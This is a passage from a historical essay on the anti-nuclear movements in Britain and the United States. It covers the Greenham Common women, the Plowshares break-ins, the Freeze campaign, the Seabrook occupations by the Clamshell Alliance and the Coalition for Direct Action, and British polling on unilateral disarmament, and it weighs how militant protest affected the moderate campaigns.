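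Such admiration did not help persuade anyone else. In 1986 CND launched a professional publicity campaign aimed especially at women, with messages from "people like us". A follow-up report found that the campaign reassured sympathisers but did "little to make any impression on the non-sympathetic". CND had learned from Greenham that women were an important audience, but its advertisers could not reproduce the appeal that had drawn 30,000 of them to an air base in December.

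Claims about the camp's long-term influence are harder to assess. A former camper writing in Chatham House's *Date with history* (2023) links the women to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and the Nobel Peace Prize that its campaigners won. She adds that they achieved "a lot but not enough". Some people worked on both campaigns, but many others also worked for the treaty, which came more than thirty years after the camp was at its largest.

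### Parties and police

CND kept its allies in the opposition parties despite the camp. Labour's conference backed unilateral disarmament again in 1983, a few months after the party's election defeat, under its new leader, Neil Kinnock, a CND member. In September 1984 the Liberal Assembly voted 611 to 556 to remove American nuclear bases from Britain, against the advice of its leader, David Steel. Both votes came when newspapers were at their most hostile to the women. They show that politicians who wanted to support CND's aims did not feel that the camp prevented them from doing so. They don't show what the wider public thought, because conference delegates are more committed than ordinary voters.

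The Conservatives showed little sign of becoming more willing to talk to CND in order to avoid dealing with the Greenham women. Ministers had already decided to accept the missiles and thought their defence policy would win votes, so they could treat both groups as opponents.

Police interest in CND extended to its lawful events. *Spying on the CND* (Cutcher, 2016) describes files on CND demonstrations in 1983 and 1984, mainly a human chain, from Special Branch, the police section that dealt with political threats. The files include threat assessments and correspondence with the Home Office and Downing Street. A protest around nuclear bases in an election year would probably have attracted this attention even without the camp. MI5 had been watching CND long before the camp existed, and the police could cite CND's own vote for direct action as a reason to monitor its crowds.

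## Property damage in American campaigns: the Plowshares actions and Seabrook

While the women at Greenham Common cut fences, a small group of mostly Catholic activists in the United States attacked the weapons themselves. In a Plowshares action, a few people enter a weapons factory or a military base, hammer on equipment, pour their own blood over it, then pray and wait for arrest. The activists took the name from Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into plowshares, and they call the break-ins "acts of disarmament". They were so few that any effect on the lawful campaign would be hard to find, though one might expect it to have been harmful, since few moderates would have wanted to defend such tactics in public.

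### King of Prussia

The method came from protests against the Vietnam War. In October 1967 Philip Berrigan, a Catholic priest, and three others poured blood over conscription records in a Baltimore draft office. The following May he, his brother Daniel and seven others burned draft files with home-made napalm at Catonsville, Maryland, in front of film crews they had tipped off. By one estimate, activists raided 53 draft boards between 1968 and 1972. Sharon Erickson Nepstad, the sociologist who has written the main studies of the movement, quotes Philip Berrigan's complaint in *Moral Witness and Political Instrumentality in U.S. Peace Movements* that "the government was going to let us carry picket signs and write letters indefinitely". Russell had argued for breaking the law on similar grounds.

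The raids publicised opposition to the draft and also obstructed it, because the records existed only on paper. Fifteen activists in Chicago destroyed an estimated 50,000 files. This may have kept some men out of Vietnam, although officials may have called up others instead.

After the war the same circle turned to nuclear weapons. On 9 September 1980, eight people went to a General Electric plant at King of Prussia, Pennsylvania, that made the nose cones for Mark 12A warheads. Waging Nonviolence (2020) names them as the Berrigan brothers, Father Carl Kabat, Sister Anne Montgomery, Molly Rush, Dean Hammer, Elmer Maas and John Schuchardt. They had made fake employee cards and walked in with the morning shift, carrying household hammers and baby bottles filled with their blood. To their surprise, the room that held the nose cones was unlocked. They dented two of them, poured blood over equipment,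 blueprints and work orders, then knelt to say the Lord's Prayer and sing hymns. In a statement issued after their arrest, they accused General Electric of "an enormous larceny against the poor".

The activists regarded all this as nonviolent, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Berrigans face charges over damage to warheads*, they had allegedly restrained a guard, and the initial charges included assault. In 1981 a jury convicted them of burglary, conspiracy and criminal mischief.

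The defendants hoped to use the trial to challenge the legality of the weapons. They argued that international law after the Nuremberg trials prohibited mass killing, and that first-strike warheads were illegal because they had no other purpose. The judge rejected the argument and sentenced them to between 18 months and ten years. During the trial, police arrested four of them for going back into the plant, according to KOP History's *Plowshares Eight*.

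A lower court threw out the convictions, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court restored them by four votes to three in November 1985 (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1985). After ten years of appeals, the courts resentenced all eight to time already served, which ranged from several days to 17½ months, according to the movement's own account in Kings Bay Plowshares 7's *Plowshares History*.

### Prison and persistence

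In *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* (2008), Nepstad counts about 200 people in nearly 80 actions since 1980. American participants typically received one to two years in prison, though some received up to 18. Prosecutors usually charge participants with damaging property and sometimes add a much more serious offence against national defence.

In October 2002, three Dominican nuns, Ardeth Platte, Carol Gilbert and Jackie Hudson, cut through two gates at a missile silo in Colorado. They hammered on the silo and the tracks that move its lid, and poured blood in the shape of a cross. The charge of obstructing national defence carried up to twenty years, and the property charge up to ten more. The judge barred them from using international law in their defence and sentenced them to 41, 33 and 30 months. Gilbert told the court she "knew this little hammer wasn't going to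 stop the Minuteman missile".

In July 2012 three activists, including Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 weapons complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and defaced a uranium storage building. A jury convicted them of sabotage and property damage. The judge gave Rice 35 months and each of the two men 62 months. In 2015 a federal appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the three meant to interfere with national defence. They went free after about two years in custody.

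Seven activists entered the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia in April 2018. A jury convicted all of them in 2019 of conspiracy, trespass and destruction of property, and the judge sentenced them to terms of ten to 33 months. According to NPR's *Longtime Anti-Nuclear Activists Face Prison, Again, After Breaking Into Naval Base* (2020), they were trying to revive the anti-nuclear movement, frustrated that hardly anyone seemed to be paying attention.

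Nepstad's research explains why the movement has lasted and why it has stayed small. Most protest movements grow when people think they can win and shrink when people lose hope. Plowshares activists practise what the scholar Barbara Epstein calls the politics of moral witness. They act because they think silence would be wrong, even when they expect to fail. Many of them quote a letter in which the monk Thomas Merton advised a young activist, "Do not depend on the hope of results." Because they never expected quick success, they have less reason to give up without it. They also live and work in close communities, whose members can look after a prisoner's children.

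Nepstad compared the American movement with its counterparts in the Netherlands, Germany, Australia, Sweden and Britain, which did less well. Some struggled on for years, and others never got beyond a few actions.

The same outlook limited the movement's size. Nepstad argues in an earlier article, *Disciples and Dissenters* (2004), that such groups choose tactics partly to fit their beliefs and values, not only for effectiveness. Activists who judged an action by its faithfulness had no incentive to change a tactic that the public had stopped noticing. The draft raids had shocked people because they were new, but Plowshares groups repeated the same break-in for decades, and Nepstad thinks it became routine. The prospect of a year or two in prison must also have discouraged most potential recruits, although she does not try to measure how much each cause contributed.

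### The Freeze campaign's distance

The Freeze campaign was the largest moderate organisation in the American movement, and its founders took care to look respectable. Randall Forsberg, the defence researcher who wrote its founding proposal in 1980, wanted it to be "very middle class". At a conference in Washington in March 1981, activists chose to focus on the freeze and leave aside broader attacks on militarism. *Calling to Halt*, Bradford Martin's history of the campaign, reports that Harold Willens, the millionaire who financed it in California, advised its national coordinator, Randy Kehler, to "scrap the 1960s retreads". Willens was referring to the campaign's own veterans, but his advice would have ruled out the Berrigans too.

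The civil disobedience debated in the Freeze campaign was mainly peaceful trespass, which was much milder than hammering on warheads. *What lies ahead for the nuclear freeze campaign?* (Davidson, 1985) describes the decisive vote, in which the campaign's national convention in late 1985 rejected sponsorship of civil disobedience by the national office, 118 to 98. More than 600 delegates attended, so most did not or could not vote on the question. Members of the campaign's direct action task force then began forming a new organisation. Davidson was a Freeze activist in Illinois who wrote for a Marxist newspaper and wanted the campaign to build alliances on the left.

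American Peace Test organised trespasses at the nuclear test site in Nevada. Its split with the Freeze campaign over law-breaking was mild. The Freeze campaign co-sponsored a demonstration on the first day of the new group's first national protest, according to NTS Peace Camp's *Putting it on the Line*. The two organisations divided the work as CND and the Direct Action Committee had at Harrington in 1960, with one group marching lawfully beside another that expected arrest.

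The Plowshares activists probably influenced this change indirectly. In Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), a former protester at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California writes that the Plowshares actions inspired his group, which went to jail for nonviolent protest without damaging anything. He found the Freeze campaign "chary of direct action", and his circle distrusted it because it sometimes seemed more interested in halting the arms race than in abolishing the weapons. The Plowshares example reached people who would never have damaged a missile themselves, and some of his group's methods reached Freeze members. This is weak evidence for the culture of defiance that Chenoweth and Schock describe, since it rests on one man's memory thirty years later.

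Kretschmer's account of radicals and moderates fighting for control of the movement needs some qualification here, because Nepstad found that the Plowshares leaders were withdrawing from the wider movement. Philip Berrigan gave up his affiliation with two religious peace groups, the Catholic Peace Fellowship and Clergy and Laity Concerned, because he thought them too liberal and unwilling to take risks. Daniel Berrigan criticised the peace movement for its fixation on political results. Since the Plowshares leaders had left the coalitions, they could hardly have been trying to run them. The struggle for control more likely involved other radicals who stayed in the coalitions and wanted the Freeze campaign to oppose militarism as a whole.

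### Bishops and Catholic readers

The American Catholic bishops were also moderates in this movement, and they had more reason than the Freeze campaign to worry about the Berrigans, because priests and nuns broke into the plants in the Church's name. The bishops opposed the arms race independently. In 1976 they called nuclear weapons evil and condemned the threat to destroy whole populations. Their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, rejected the first use of nuclear weapons, accepted deterrence only as a temporary condition on the way to disarmament, and endorsed a halt to testing, production and deployment much like the one the Freeze campaign wanted.

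Catholic leaders had objected to destructive protest since the 1960s. The archbishop of Baltimore thought the draft raid there was "likely to alienate great numbers of sincere men in the cause of peace". Nine days after the King of Prussia break-in, the editors of Philadelphia's diocesan newspaper called destructive raids on private property "juvenile and probably even immoral". They also called it naïve, and possibly immoral, to suggest that the United States scrap its weapons unilaterally, so they would presumably have disagreed with the Berrigans even if the Berrigans had only carried placards.

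Nepstad relies on the historian Penelope Adams Moon's study of articles and letters about these protests in Catholic periodicals. Some readers condemned the activists, and one thought they might make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. Others compared them to the prophets. Moon found far fewer articles and letters than during the Vietnam War. Most letter-writers now argued about nuclear weapons, whereas earlier ones had argued about whether priests should protest at all. The draft raids may therefore have accustomed Catholics to protest by the clergy, while somewhat damaging the clergy's reputation at the time.

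Moon thinks the bishops' opposition to nuclear weapons made Catholic anti-nuclear protest less objectionable to potential critics. If so, the moderates helped the militants. The Plowshares activists probably did not push the bishops into opposing the arms race, because the bishops' 1976 statement and several papal condemnations came before the King of Prussia action. The activists could still have influenced how quickly or how far the bishops moved between 1980 and 1983, but Moon's evidence from letters pages does not show whether they did.

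Catholic peace groups kept their distance for practical reasons. According to Moon, many of their members saw the Berrigans' reputation as a liability, especially if they needed a bishop's support for a project. Philip had secretly married a nun while still a priest, and Daniel had gone into hiding after his conviction for the Catonsville raid. Moon suggests that diocesan officials, who shared the Berrigans' opinion of the arms race, avoided both endorsing and condemning them by limiting newspaper coverage. She infers this from the newspapers' silence, but also offers another explanation for that silence, which is that by the 1980s bishops had closed many liberal Catholic newspapers to save money and put priests in charge of others.

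Nepstad told the website Religion Dispatches that the peace movement had not settled the debate over property damage, according to Waging Nonviolence's *What makes protest violent?* (2009). Most moderates did not need to settle it, since they were not planning such actions or being held responsible for them.

### Could so small a flank have an effect?

Activists carried out about three Plowshares actions a year, with an average of between two and three people in each. The Central Park rally of June 1982 drew roughly 750,000 people, by Martin's count. The Freeze campaign was far more visible to the public than the Plowshares movement, so most Americans would have formed their opinion of the Freeze without considering Plowshares.

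Public support for the freeze survived the break-ins. In November 1980, two months after King of Prussia, voters in three districts of western Massachusetts backed a freeze by three to two. A New York Times/CBS poll found 72% in favour, although the proportions roughly reversed if the freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead. In 1982 about 18 million people nationwide voted on freeze resolutions, and 60% supported them. These figures rule out a disastrous effect, but they are little help in detecting a small one. Suppose one American in twenty heard about a particular action, and support for the freeze among those people changed by four points because of it. National support would change by only 0.2 points, and with support near 72%, a pollster would need nearly 400,000 respondents in each of two polls to distinguish that change from chance.

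No poll of that size exists, so the missing evidence can't show whether there was a small effect. Missing evidence is more informative where researchers have looked and an effect should have left a trace. Moon searched the Catholic press, whose readers were the part of the public most likely to care, and found declining interest rather than a growing backlash. Her result is weaker because editors did not print every letter.

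The Reagan administration could have used a damaging association with the Plowshares movement in its campaign against the freeze. But in the attacks that Martin describes, President Reagan blamed "foreign agents" for manipulating sincere people, and the commentator William F. Buckley called freeze supporters Communist dupes. Neither accusation depended on break-ins. The most effective attack was Reagan's March 1983 proposal for a missile defence, which offered frightened voters a different remedy.

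Opponents of the freeze inside the Presbyterian Church used the radical language of a church booklet against the moderates. Many congregations had endorsed the freeze, and in 1985 a church body published the booklet, which asked whether Presbyterians were now "called to resistance". According to the Presbyterian Historical Society's *The nuclear freeze*, opponents seized on the word "resistance" and identified members of the peace movement as communist fellow-travellers. In 1986 a new group formed to argue against resistance and for deterrence. The word alone gave opponents an opening, since no one had damaged any property on the church's behalf.

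The records are also inconclusive on the other measures. The Freeze campaign's membership and funding rose with fear of war after 1980, and nobody seems to have identified donors who gave, or refused to give, because of the Plowshares movement. Police and courts punished the Plowshares activists heavily, but there is no clear sign that lawful groups suffered as a result. Arguments over law-breaking did weaken the campaign's unity, but they were about trespass in Nevada, and the Plowshares activists' example was only in the background.

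Martin thinks the Freeze campaign suffered from having no militant wing capable of direct action, which made it easier for politicians to adopt the word "freeze" while changing its meaning. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution that covered only weapons whose limits both sides could verify and would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. Within weeks, both houses voted money for the new MX missile. On this argument, the Plowshares activists could not help the Freeze campaign as militants sometimes help moderates, because they were few and had cut themselves off from political bargaining.

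Research on the Vietnam War gives some support to the idea. Nepstad summarises a study by the sociologists Doug McAdam and Yang Su, which found that more extreme protests, including riots and property destruction, slowed the pace of anti-war votes in Congress but made members more likely to vote for peace. Nepstad cautions that nobody knows whether this applies to other movements and periods. The Freeze campaign's militants also seem to have had little they could threaten, because the government could build missiles without the public's help, whereas the draft had depended on the co-operation of millions of young men. A larger militant wing might also have driven away the Republican and middle-class supporters who had made politicians take the campaign seriously.

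### The Clamshell Alliance

Unlike the Plowshares movement, the Clamshell Alliance had a mass following. It opposed a nuclear power station with two reactors at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, so its experience bears on the campaigns against nuclear weapons only by analogy. But it had many of the same kinds of members as the disarmament movement, used methods that movement later adopted, and had to decide whether a nonviolent protest could include cutting a fence.

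Lawful opponents had been fighting the plant since 1969. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League and others objected before the licensing board, and in early 1976 several towns, including Seabrook, voted against it. The board approved construction that June. Local activists then formed the Clamshell Alliance and decided to occupy the site. They trained every participant in nonviolence, divided them into small "affinity groups" and made decisions by consensus. They also had an informal rule against damaging property, which they hoped would reassure local residents and avoid provoking the police. *Taking Direct Action*, the Alliance's own history, describes a plan to multiply the number of occupiers by ten with each occupation.

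| Date | Organiser | Protest at Seabrook | People | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 1976 | Clamshell Alliance | Occupation by New Hampshire residents | 18 | 18 |
| 22 August 1976 | Clamshell Alliance | Occupation | 180 | 179 |
| 30 April 1977 | Clamshell Alliance | Overnight occupation | About 1,800 | 1,415 |
| June 1978 | Clamshell Alliance | Lawful rally on the site | 18,000 to 20,000 | None reported |
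| March 1979 | Clamshell Alliance | Blockade of the reactor delivery | Hundreds | 170 |
| October 1979 | Coalition for Direct Action | Attempted occupation, with fence-cutting | About 2,000 | No figure |
| May 1980 | Coalition for Direct Action | Attempted occupation | About 1,500 | At least 33 |

The 1977 occupation made the Alliance famous. Police from three states let the occupiers walk on to the site and arrested those who stayed into the next day. Many refused bail, so New Hampshire had to hold them in National Guard armouries at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. After 13 days it released the more than 500 people still in custody. Activists across the country formed similar alliances, such as Abalone, Crabshell and Sunflower.

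The Clamshell Alliance was a radical flank to the lawful objectors at Seabrook, and it seems to have helped them more than it hurt them. It brought national attention to a dispute that had gone badly for them at the licensing board. It also deliberately held lawful rallies before its occupations, with speakers from groups that were fighting the plant in court. It isn't clear whether the objectors' own membership or funds increased as a result, because accounts of Seabrook concentrate on the Alliance.

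### The fence and the attorney general's offer

By 1978 the power company had put up tall fences, and protesters would have to get through or over them to hold the next occupation, planned for 24 June. The planning committee proposed letting groups cut the fence if they wanted to, but other members objected. Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a reflection by Cindy Girvani Leerer, who sat on the Alliance's Coordinating Committee, describes the disagreement. Some who favored cutting simply wanted to get in, while others thought destroying property was a necessary response to the greater destruction by the industry and the state. Some opponents considered it a form of violence, and others, including Leerer, thought it would damage the Alliance's credibility. Both sides quoted the founding statement, which allowed "means which put life before property".

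Tom Rath, the state's attorney general, knew about the argument because the police were spying on the Alliance. A few weeks before the occupation, he offered the Alliance a lawful rally on the site instead and announced the offer through the press. The Coordinating Committee responded with conditions, including an immediate end to construction, and the press and the state took this as a refusal.

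Meanwhile, local support was disappearing. Newspapers warned of an invasion by out-of-state "terrorists", and some residents received threats of retaliation if they let occupiers camp on their land. At an emergency meeting, local supporters asked the Alliance to cancel the occupation. All but one of the landowners withdrew the use of their land. After a very long meeting, the Coordinating Committee accepted Rath's offer without consulting the local groups that normally made such decisions.

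The landowners' withdrawal is unusually good evidence that the prospect of property damage can hurt an organisation, because they gave their reasons at the time and the Alliance badly needed what they withdrew. Governor Meldrim Thomson had also accused the Alliance of violent plans in 1977, but several farms hosted the occupiers anyway. In 1978 the accusation was easier to believe because some members really did want to cut the fence. But the Alliance also expected ten times as many people that year, and a larger crowd would worry landowners even if nobody brought bolt-cutters. The landowners feared violence by the police as well as by protesters.

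Rath's offer is also a clear example of an official making a concession to moderates to avoid dealing with militants. He would hardly have invited thousands of opponents on to the site if they had not been planning to occupy it. The moderates gained a good deal from the offer. Between 18,000 and 20,000 people came, finally achieving the tenfold increase the Alliance had planned, though at a legal event. They included many local people who would not have joined an act of civil disobedience, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, whose author worked in the Alliance's office. The governor's rival rally for nuclear power attracted about 1,000.

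But Rath had timed his offer to exploit the division, and he succeeded. Activists who had spent months training for an occupation felt betrayed by the decision and by how the committee had made it. The Alliance never regained its numbers or its standing. Leerer blames both the offer and the Alliance's preoccupation with ever-larger occupations, and believes the divisions would have destroyed the Alliance even if the occupation had gone ahead. She had supported the decision, which gave her a reason to believe this. The anthropologist Gary Downey, whom Kretschmer cites, similarly found that the Alliance's decentralised structure could not accommodate members who wanted different things.

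### The Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook

Members who wanted to cut the fence formed their own organisation, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania that March had made nuclear power a national concern, so it was a good time to recruit. About 2,000 people came to the Coalition's first occupation in October. They brought bolt-cutters, grappling hooks and wooden shields, and the police met them with tear gas, batons and fire hoses. The Alliance's history records that they pulled down fences and entered the site before police dispersed them, but according to The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*, they tried for three days to break through the fence and failed.

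The second attempt, on Memorial Day weekend in 1980, was smaller. Shipp reported in *New Hampshire thwarts occupation of nuclear site* that the National Guard and police from five states used clubs, dogs, mace and fire hoses against some 1,500 people, arrested at least 33 and kept the site closed. Eight people had been hurt by that Sunday.

The police used far more force than in 1977, yet the state fared better with the public. NH Radical History says the public saw the state's behaviour more favourably than the demonstrators'. Writers on backfire would expect this when protesters bring grappling hooks. But the account cites no poll, and its writer belonged to the side that opposed these tactics. The state also had a new governor, Hugh Gallen, a Democrat who had beaten Thomson in November 1978 by opposing higher electricity bills to pay for the plant. Thomson's harsh handling of the earlier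 occupations had helped the Alliance, and Gallen was harder to portray as a villain.

Other members of the Alliance had kept working within the system. One of its founders, Jeff Brummer, had campaigned to make the plant's financing the main issue in the governor's race. Gallen, who won, soon signed a law that stopped the company from charging customers for a plant that was not yet producing power. The fence-cutting began a year after the election, so it cannot have affected the vote.

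The Alliance did not disown the Coalition. In January 1980, three months after the first fence-cutting, its members met for two days in Providence and agreed to support any protest that did not involve "violence against people". Many took this as an endorsement of the Coalition's tactics, since its organisers had described the cutting as violence against property only. The agreement was meant to heal the split, but it also gave up the distinction that had allowed landowners and local officials to trust the Alliance, though few of them still supported it by then.

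The militants were impatient with the Alliance. *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?*, in the anarchist paper Fifth Estate, attacked it for stopping its own occupiers from cutting or climbing the fence, and called the result "a media event". After the failure of May 1980, the Alliance turned to education and outreach alongside other peace groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest*.

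The company went bankrupt in 1987, after cancelling one of the two reactors. In 1989, when the other was about to receive its operating licence, more than 1,000 protesters returned to Seabrook and used ladders to get over the fence without cutting it. The reactor began commercial operation the following year.

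## Opinion polls during the British campaigns

Gallup asked the British about giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally in February 1958, the month of CND's first public meeting, and by the early 1980s several companies were asking similar questions. The results offer a rough test of whether protesters who broke the law turned the public against disarmament. Hugh Berrington, a professor of politics at Newcastle, collected many of these results in a 1989 study. The table follows Rai's *Bruce's Tribe*, which lists Berrington's figures with the question wording for each.

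| Date | Pollster | Position | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1954 | Gallup | "we should not use atomic weapons in any circumstance" | 24% |
| April 1960 | Gallup | "Give up nuclear weapons entirely" | 20% |
| May 1963 | Gallup | "Give up nuclear weapons entirely" | 23% |
| July 1963 | NOP | Give up the independent deterrent | 24% |
| August 1963 | Butler and Stokes | "nothing to do with nuclear weapons under any circumstances" | 15% |
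| July 1964 | NOP | Give up the independent deterrent | 16% |
| June 1968 | Gallup | Agree with people who want Britain to give up nuclear weapons | 38% |
| September 1980 | Gallup | A "good idea" to give them up "whatever other countries decide" | 21% |
| October 1981 | MORI | Get rid of them "even if other countries keep theirs" | 23% |
| August 1986 | Gallup | A good idea to "give up relying on nuclear weapons for defence", whatever others decide | 33% |
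| September 1986 | Gallup | Britain should "give up relying on nuclear weapons for defence", whatever others decide | 44% |

The question wording changes in almost every row, so the last column does not show a trend. In the summer of 1963, support for giving up the bomb was 24% or 15%, depending on the question. Berrington, quoted in Peace News, concluded that answers were "easily swayed by changes in wording" and that attitudes were "fluid, ambivalent and contradictory".

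The political scientist Ben Clements reproduces a question that NOP asked in July 1963. NOP first told people that Harold Wilson had said a Labour government would run down the deterrent, then asked whether "we should or should not keep our independent deterrent". Labour supporters, who had just heard their leader's view, were about twice as likely as Conservatives to want to give it up. Respondents could also favour giving it up while wanting American weapons to protect Britain, which CND opposed. Support for giving it up fell by eight points in the following year. The Committee of 100 was in decline by then, so a backlash against sit-downs is an unlikely explanation.

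The gap between support for a non-nuclear defence and support for unilateral disarmament was widest in May 1983. Coward's doctoral thesis on forty years of polls, *Attitudes to Nuclear Defence* (1987), reports that 62% said they would prefer a defence policy "that did not rely on nuclear weapons". In the same month, Gallup found only 20% in favour of giving the weapons up whatever other countries did. Many people evidently liked the idea of a defence without nuclear weapons but did not want Britain to disarm first.

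A fair test of the militants' effect has to compare answers to the same question before and after an action. Two polls of a thousand people each must also differ by about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The difference needed was probably larger in practice, because most British pollsters used quota samples, in which interviewers choose whom to approach.

### Before and after the sit-downs of 1961

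In the early 1960s Gallup repeated two questions often enough to allow such a comparison. One asked what policy Britain should follow and offered "Give up nuclear weapons entirely" among the answers. The other asked what people thought of Britain abandoning its hydrogen bombs "even if other countries did not do so". The table gives Coward's figures.

| Date | Give up entirely | Give up hydrogen bombs | Recent events |
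|---|---|---|---|
| April 1960 | 26% | | |
| May 1960 | 33% | 33% | CND's Easter march |
| July 1960 | 27% | | |
| September 1960 | 31% | | |
| October 1960 | 21% | | Labour's unilateralist vote; Committee of 100 formed |
| April 1961 | 19% | | First sit-down, without arrests |
| June 1961 | 20% | | Over 800 arrests in April |
| October 1961 | | 21% | Over 1,300 arrests in September |
| December 1961 | | 31% | Protests at Wethersfield and other bases |
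| May/June 1962 | | 22% | Wethersfield trial; 1,172 arrests in March |
| September 1962 | 23% | | Cancelled sit-down |
| December 1962 | 25% | | Cuban missile crisis |
| January/February 1963 | | 29% | |
| May 1963 | 23% | | Spies for Peace |

Coward puts support in April 1960 at 26%, while Berrington puts it at 20%. With Coward's figure, that month's answers add up to exactly 100%, so Berrington's may be a slip or come from another poll. For someone who compares only April 1960 with May 1963, support seems to rise slightly over the Committee's lifetime with Berrington's figure and to fall slightly with Coward's.

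Both comparisons leave out the large change in between. Support for giving up the weapons entirely fell from 31% to 21% between September and October 1960, then stayed between 19% and 25% until the series ended. The Committee did not hold its first sit-down until February 1961, so law-breaking cannot have caused the fall. In October 1960 the main news was Labour's conference vote and Gaitskell's promise to fight it, and some Labour voters probably sided with their leader once they had to choose. Newspapers were also reporting the Committee's launch and Russell's resignation from CND, so the quarrel between the two wings may have contributed to the fall. Support did not fall further once the arrests began.

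The hydrogen bomb question is harder to interpret. Support fell twelve points between May 1960 and October 1961, a month after the largest sit-down, then rose ten points by December, during the Committee's busiest months. A critic of the Committee could cite the fall and a supporter the rise, but neither comparison is reliable when answers could move so far in eight weeks. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in September, which would have made people warier of disarming alone whatever the protesters did.

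Approval of giving up the hydrogen bomb rose from 25% in April 1958 to 33% in May 1960, while CND was marching lawfully and direct action was still small in scale. This is consistent with Canon Collins's claim that CND was making good progress by legal means. It doesn't show that the Committee stopped that progress, because the unions, Gaitskell and the Soviet tests all intervened.

Neither of Gallup's questions mentioned CND or the Committee, so both series measure opinion of the bomb, not of the protesters.

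### Two Gallup polls in 1985

In September 1985 Gallup ran a poll for CND that asked about a British defence policy "based on the possible use of nuclear weapons". It found 46% against such a policy and 40% for it. Julian Lewis, whose pressure group Policy Research Associates existed to oppose CND, responded by paying Gallup to ask in October whether Britain should "continue to possess nuclear weapons as long as the Soviet Union has them". 68% said it should and 26% said it should not. Laurence (1985) reported in the Daily Telegraph that Gallup had interviewed 976 people, and that even Labour voters favoured keeping the weapons by 49% to 44%.

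Each side said the other's question was loaded. Lewis said CND's wording implied that having the weapons meant using them, and Meg Beresford of CND said his wording emphasised a Russian threat. Bob Wybrow, the Gallup director who organised both polls, said that neither question was grossly biased but that there were "degrees of fairness".

Both results can be accurate, since a person may want Britain to own the bomb to deter an attack and still dislike a policy that depends on firing it. If opinion did not change between the polls, at least 14% of the public must have held both views, because 46% and 68% add up to 114%.

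On 25 October the New Statesman printed a letter from Bruce Kent about CND's poll, in which he wrote that the tide was moving in CND's direction. Lewis replied in the magazine a week later, in *CND's Tide?* (Lewis 1985), that CND owed its better result to the new question and not to any change of opinion. An earlier Gallup poll supports his claim that opinion had not changed. In May 1984 Gallup asked about a defence policy that "depends on the possible use of nuclear weapons", almost the same words as CND's question, and 50% opposed it. Opposition on CND's preferred kind of question had therefore fallen by four points in sixteen months, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

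### Unilateralism during the Greenham protests

The next table gives the main poll results on unilateral disarmament in the 1980s. The Gallup and NOP figures come from Coward, and the MORI figures from *Nuclear weapons and disarmament*, in the archive of Ipsos, which later took over MORI.

| Date | Gallup | MORI | NOP | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1980 | 21% | | | Government names the cruise missile bases |
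| October 1981 | | 23% | | Greenham camp seven weeks old |
| November 1982 | 29% | | | |
| January 1983 | | 23% | | 30,000 women encircle the base; silo dance |
| February 1983 | 28% | | 17% | |
| April 1983 | 27% | | | CND's Easter chain |
| May 1983 | 20% | 19% | 16% | Run-up to the June election |
| October/November 1983 | 23% | 25% | | American invasion of Grenada; first missiles arrive |
| December 1983 | | 26% | | |
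| November/December 1986 | 29% | 31% | | Reykjavik summit |
| January 1987 | 34% | | | |
| May/June 1987 | | 24% | | Election campaign |
| December 1987 | | 30% | | INF Treaty |

In February 1983 Gallup's and NOP's results differed by eleven points on questions that Coward treats as comparable. That difference is larger than any change a protest produced within one company's series, so comparing one company's polls with the other's cannot show how a protest affected opinion.

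MORI's polls are the best test of change over time because they used identical wording in October 1981, January 1983 and October 1983. They asked whether Britain should "Get rid of all nuclear weapons in Britain, even if other countries keep theirs", and support was 23%, 23% and 25%. The camp's most famous protests took place between the first two polls. Opinion within the parties also changed little. *Public Opinion Background Note 93* (Britto, 1981), a briefing for the Conservatives, reported that 35% of Labour supporters and 9% of Conservatives were unilateralists in October 1981. In January 1983 the figures were 37% and 12%. Gallup's results were also nearly unchanged, at 29% in November 1982 and 28% in February 1983.

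I have left out of the table a MORI figure of 32% that Ipsos also lists for March 1983. *Public Opinion Background Note 153* (1983), another Conservative briefing, shows that it matches a poll MORI conducted only in Scotland. Including it would give the appearance of a nine-point surge after the winter's protests.

Public opinion stayed much the same while CND's membership multiplied. CND could recruit tens of thousands of people from the quarter of the country that already agreed with it, so the polls are a poor guide to how well the moderates were doing as an organisation.

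Elections seem to have moved opinion more than protests did. Gallup's figure fell by seven points between April and May 1983, and MORI's fell from 31% to 24% between November 1986 and May 1987, then recovered by the end of 1987. Voters were hearing Conservative attacks on Labour's defence policy in both springs. The pattern is only suggestive, because MORI changed its wording slightly each time and NOP found hardly any fall in 1983. openDemocracy's *Pro nuclear propaganda in 1983* claims that Labour's case for nuclear disarmament was largely popular, but this is hard to reconcile with MORI's May 1983 finding that 72% opposed giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally.

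### Cruise missiles

CND and the Greenham women had more public support on cruise missiles. RUSI's *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests* says that the activists "had the public on side" because 59% of Britons opposed American nuclear missiles in the autumn of 1981. The figure matches MORI's October 1981 poll, but MORI asked about "American nuclear weapons" in general, and the camp was too new to have changed many minds.

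Opinion had turned against cruise missiles before the march from Cardiff began in August 1981. In September 1980, according to Coward, 49% thought the government right to accept the missiles and 43% thought it wrong. Spare Rib's *Greenham Inside and out* reports that by April 1981 polls for the Guardian showed about half against and a third in favour.

The clearest sign of a gain from the camp is a Marplan poll for the Guardian in January 1983, a month after the encirclement. It found that 61% disapproved of the decision to base cruise missiles in Britain and 27% approved. *Spare Rib*, which supported the protest, thought this might be a temporary effect of the encirclement, because later Guardian polls returned to the old balance. The effect may also have been smaller than the Marplan poll suggests, since MORI asked about cruise a week later and found 54% against.

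Over the rest of 1983 the comparable figures moved both ways.

| Poll | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MORI, "Allow cruise missiles to be based in Britain" | January: 36% for, 54% against | 28 October: 43% for, 51% against |
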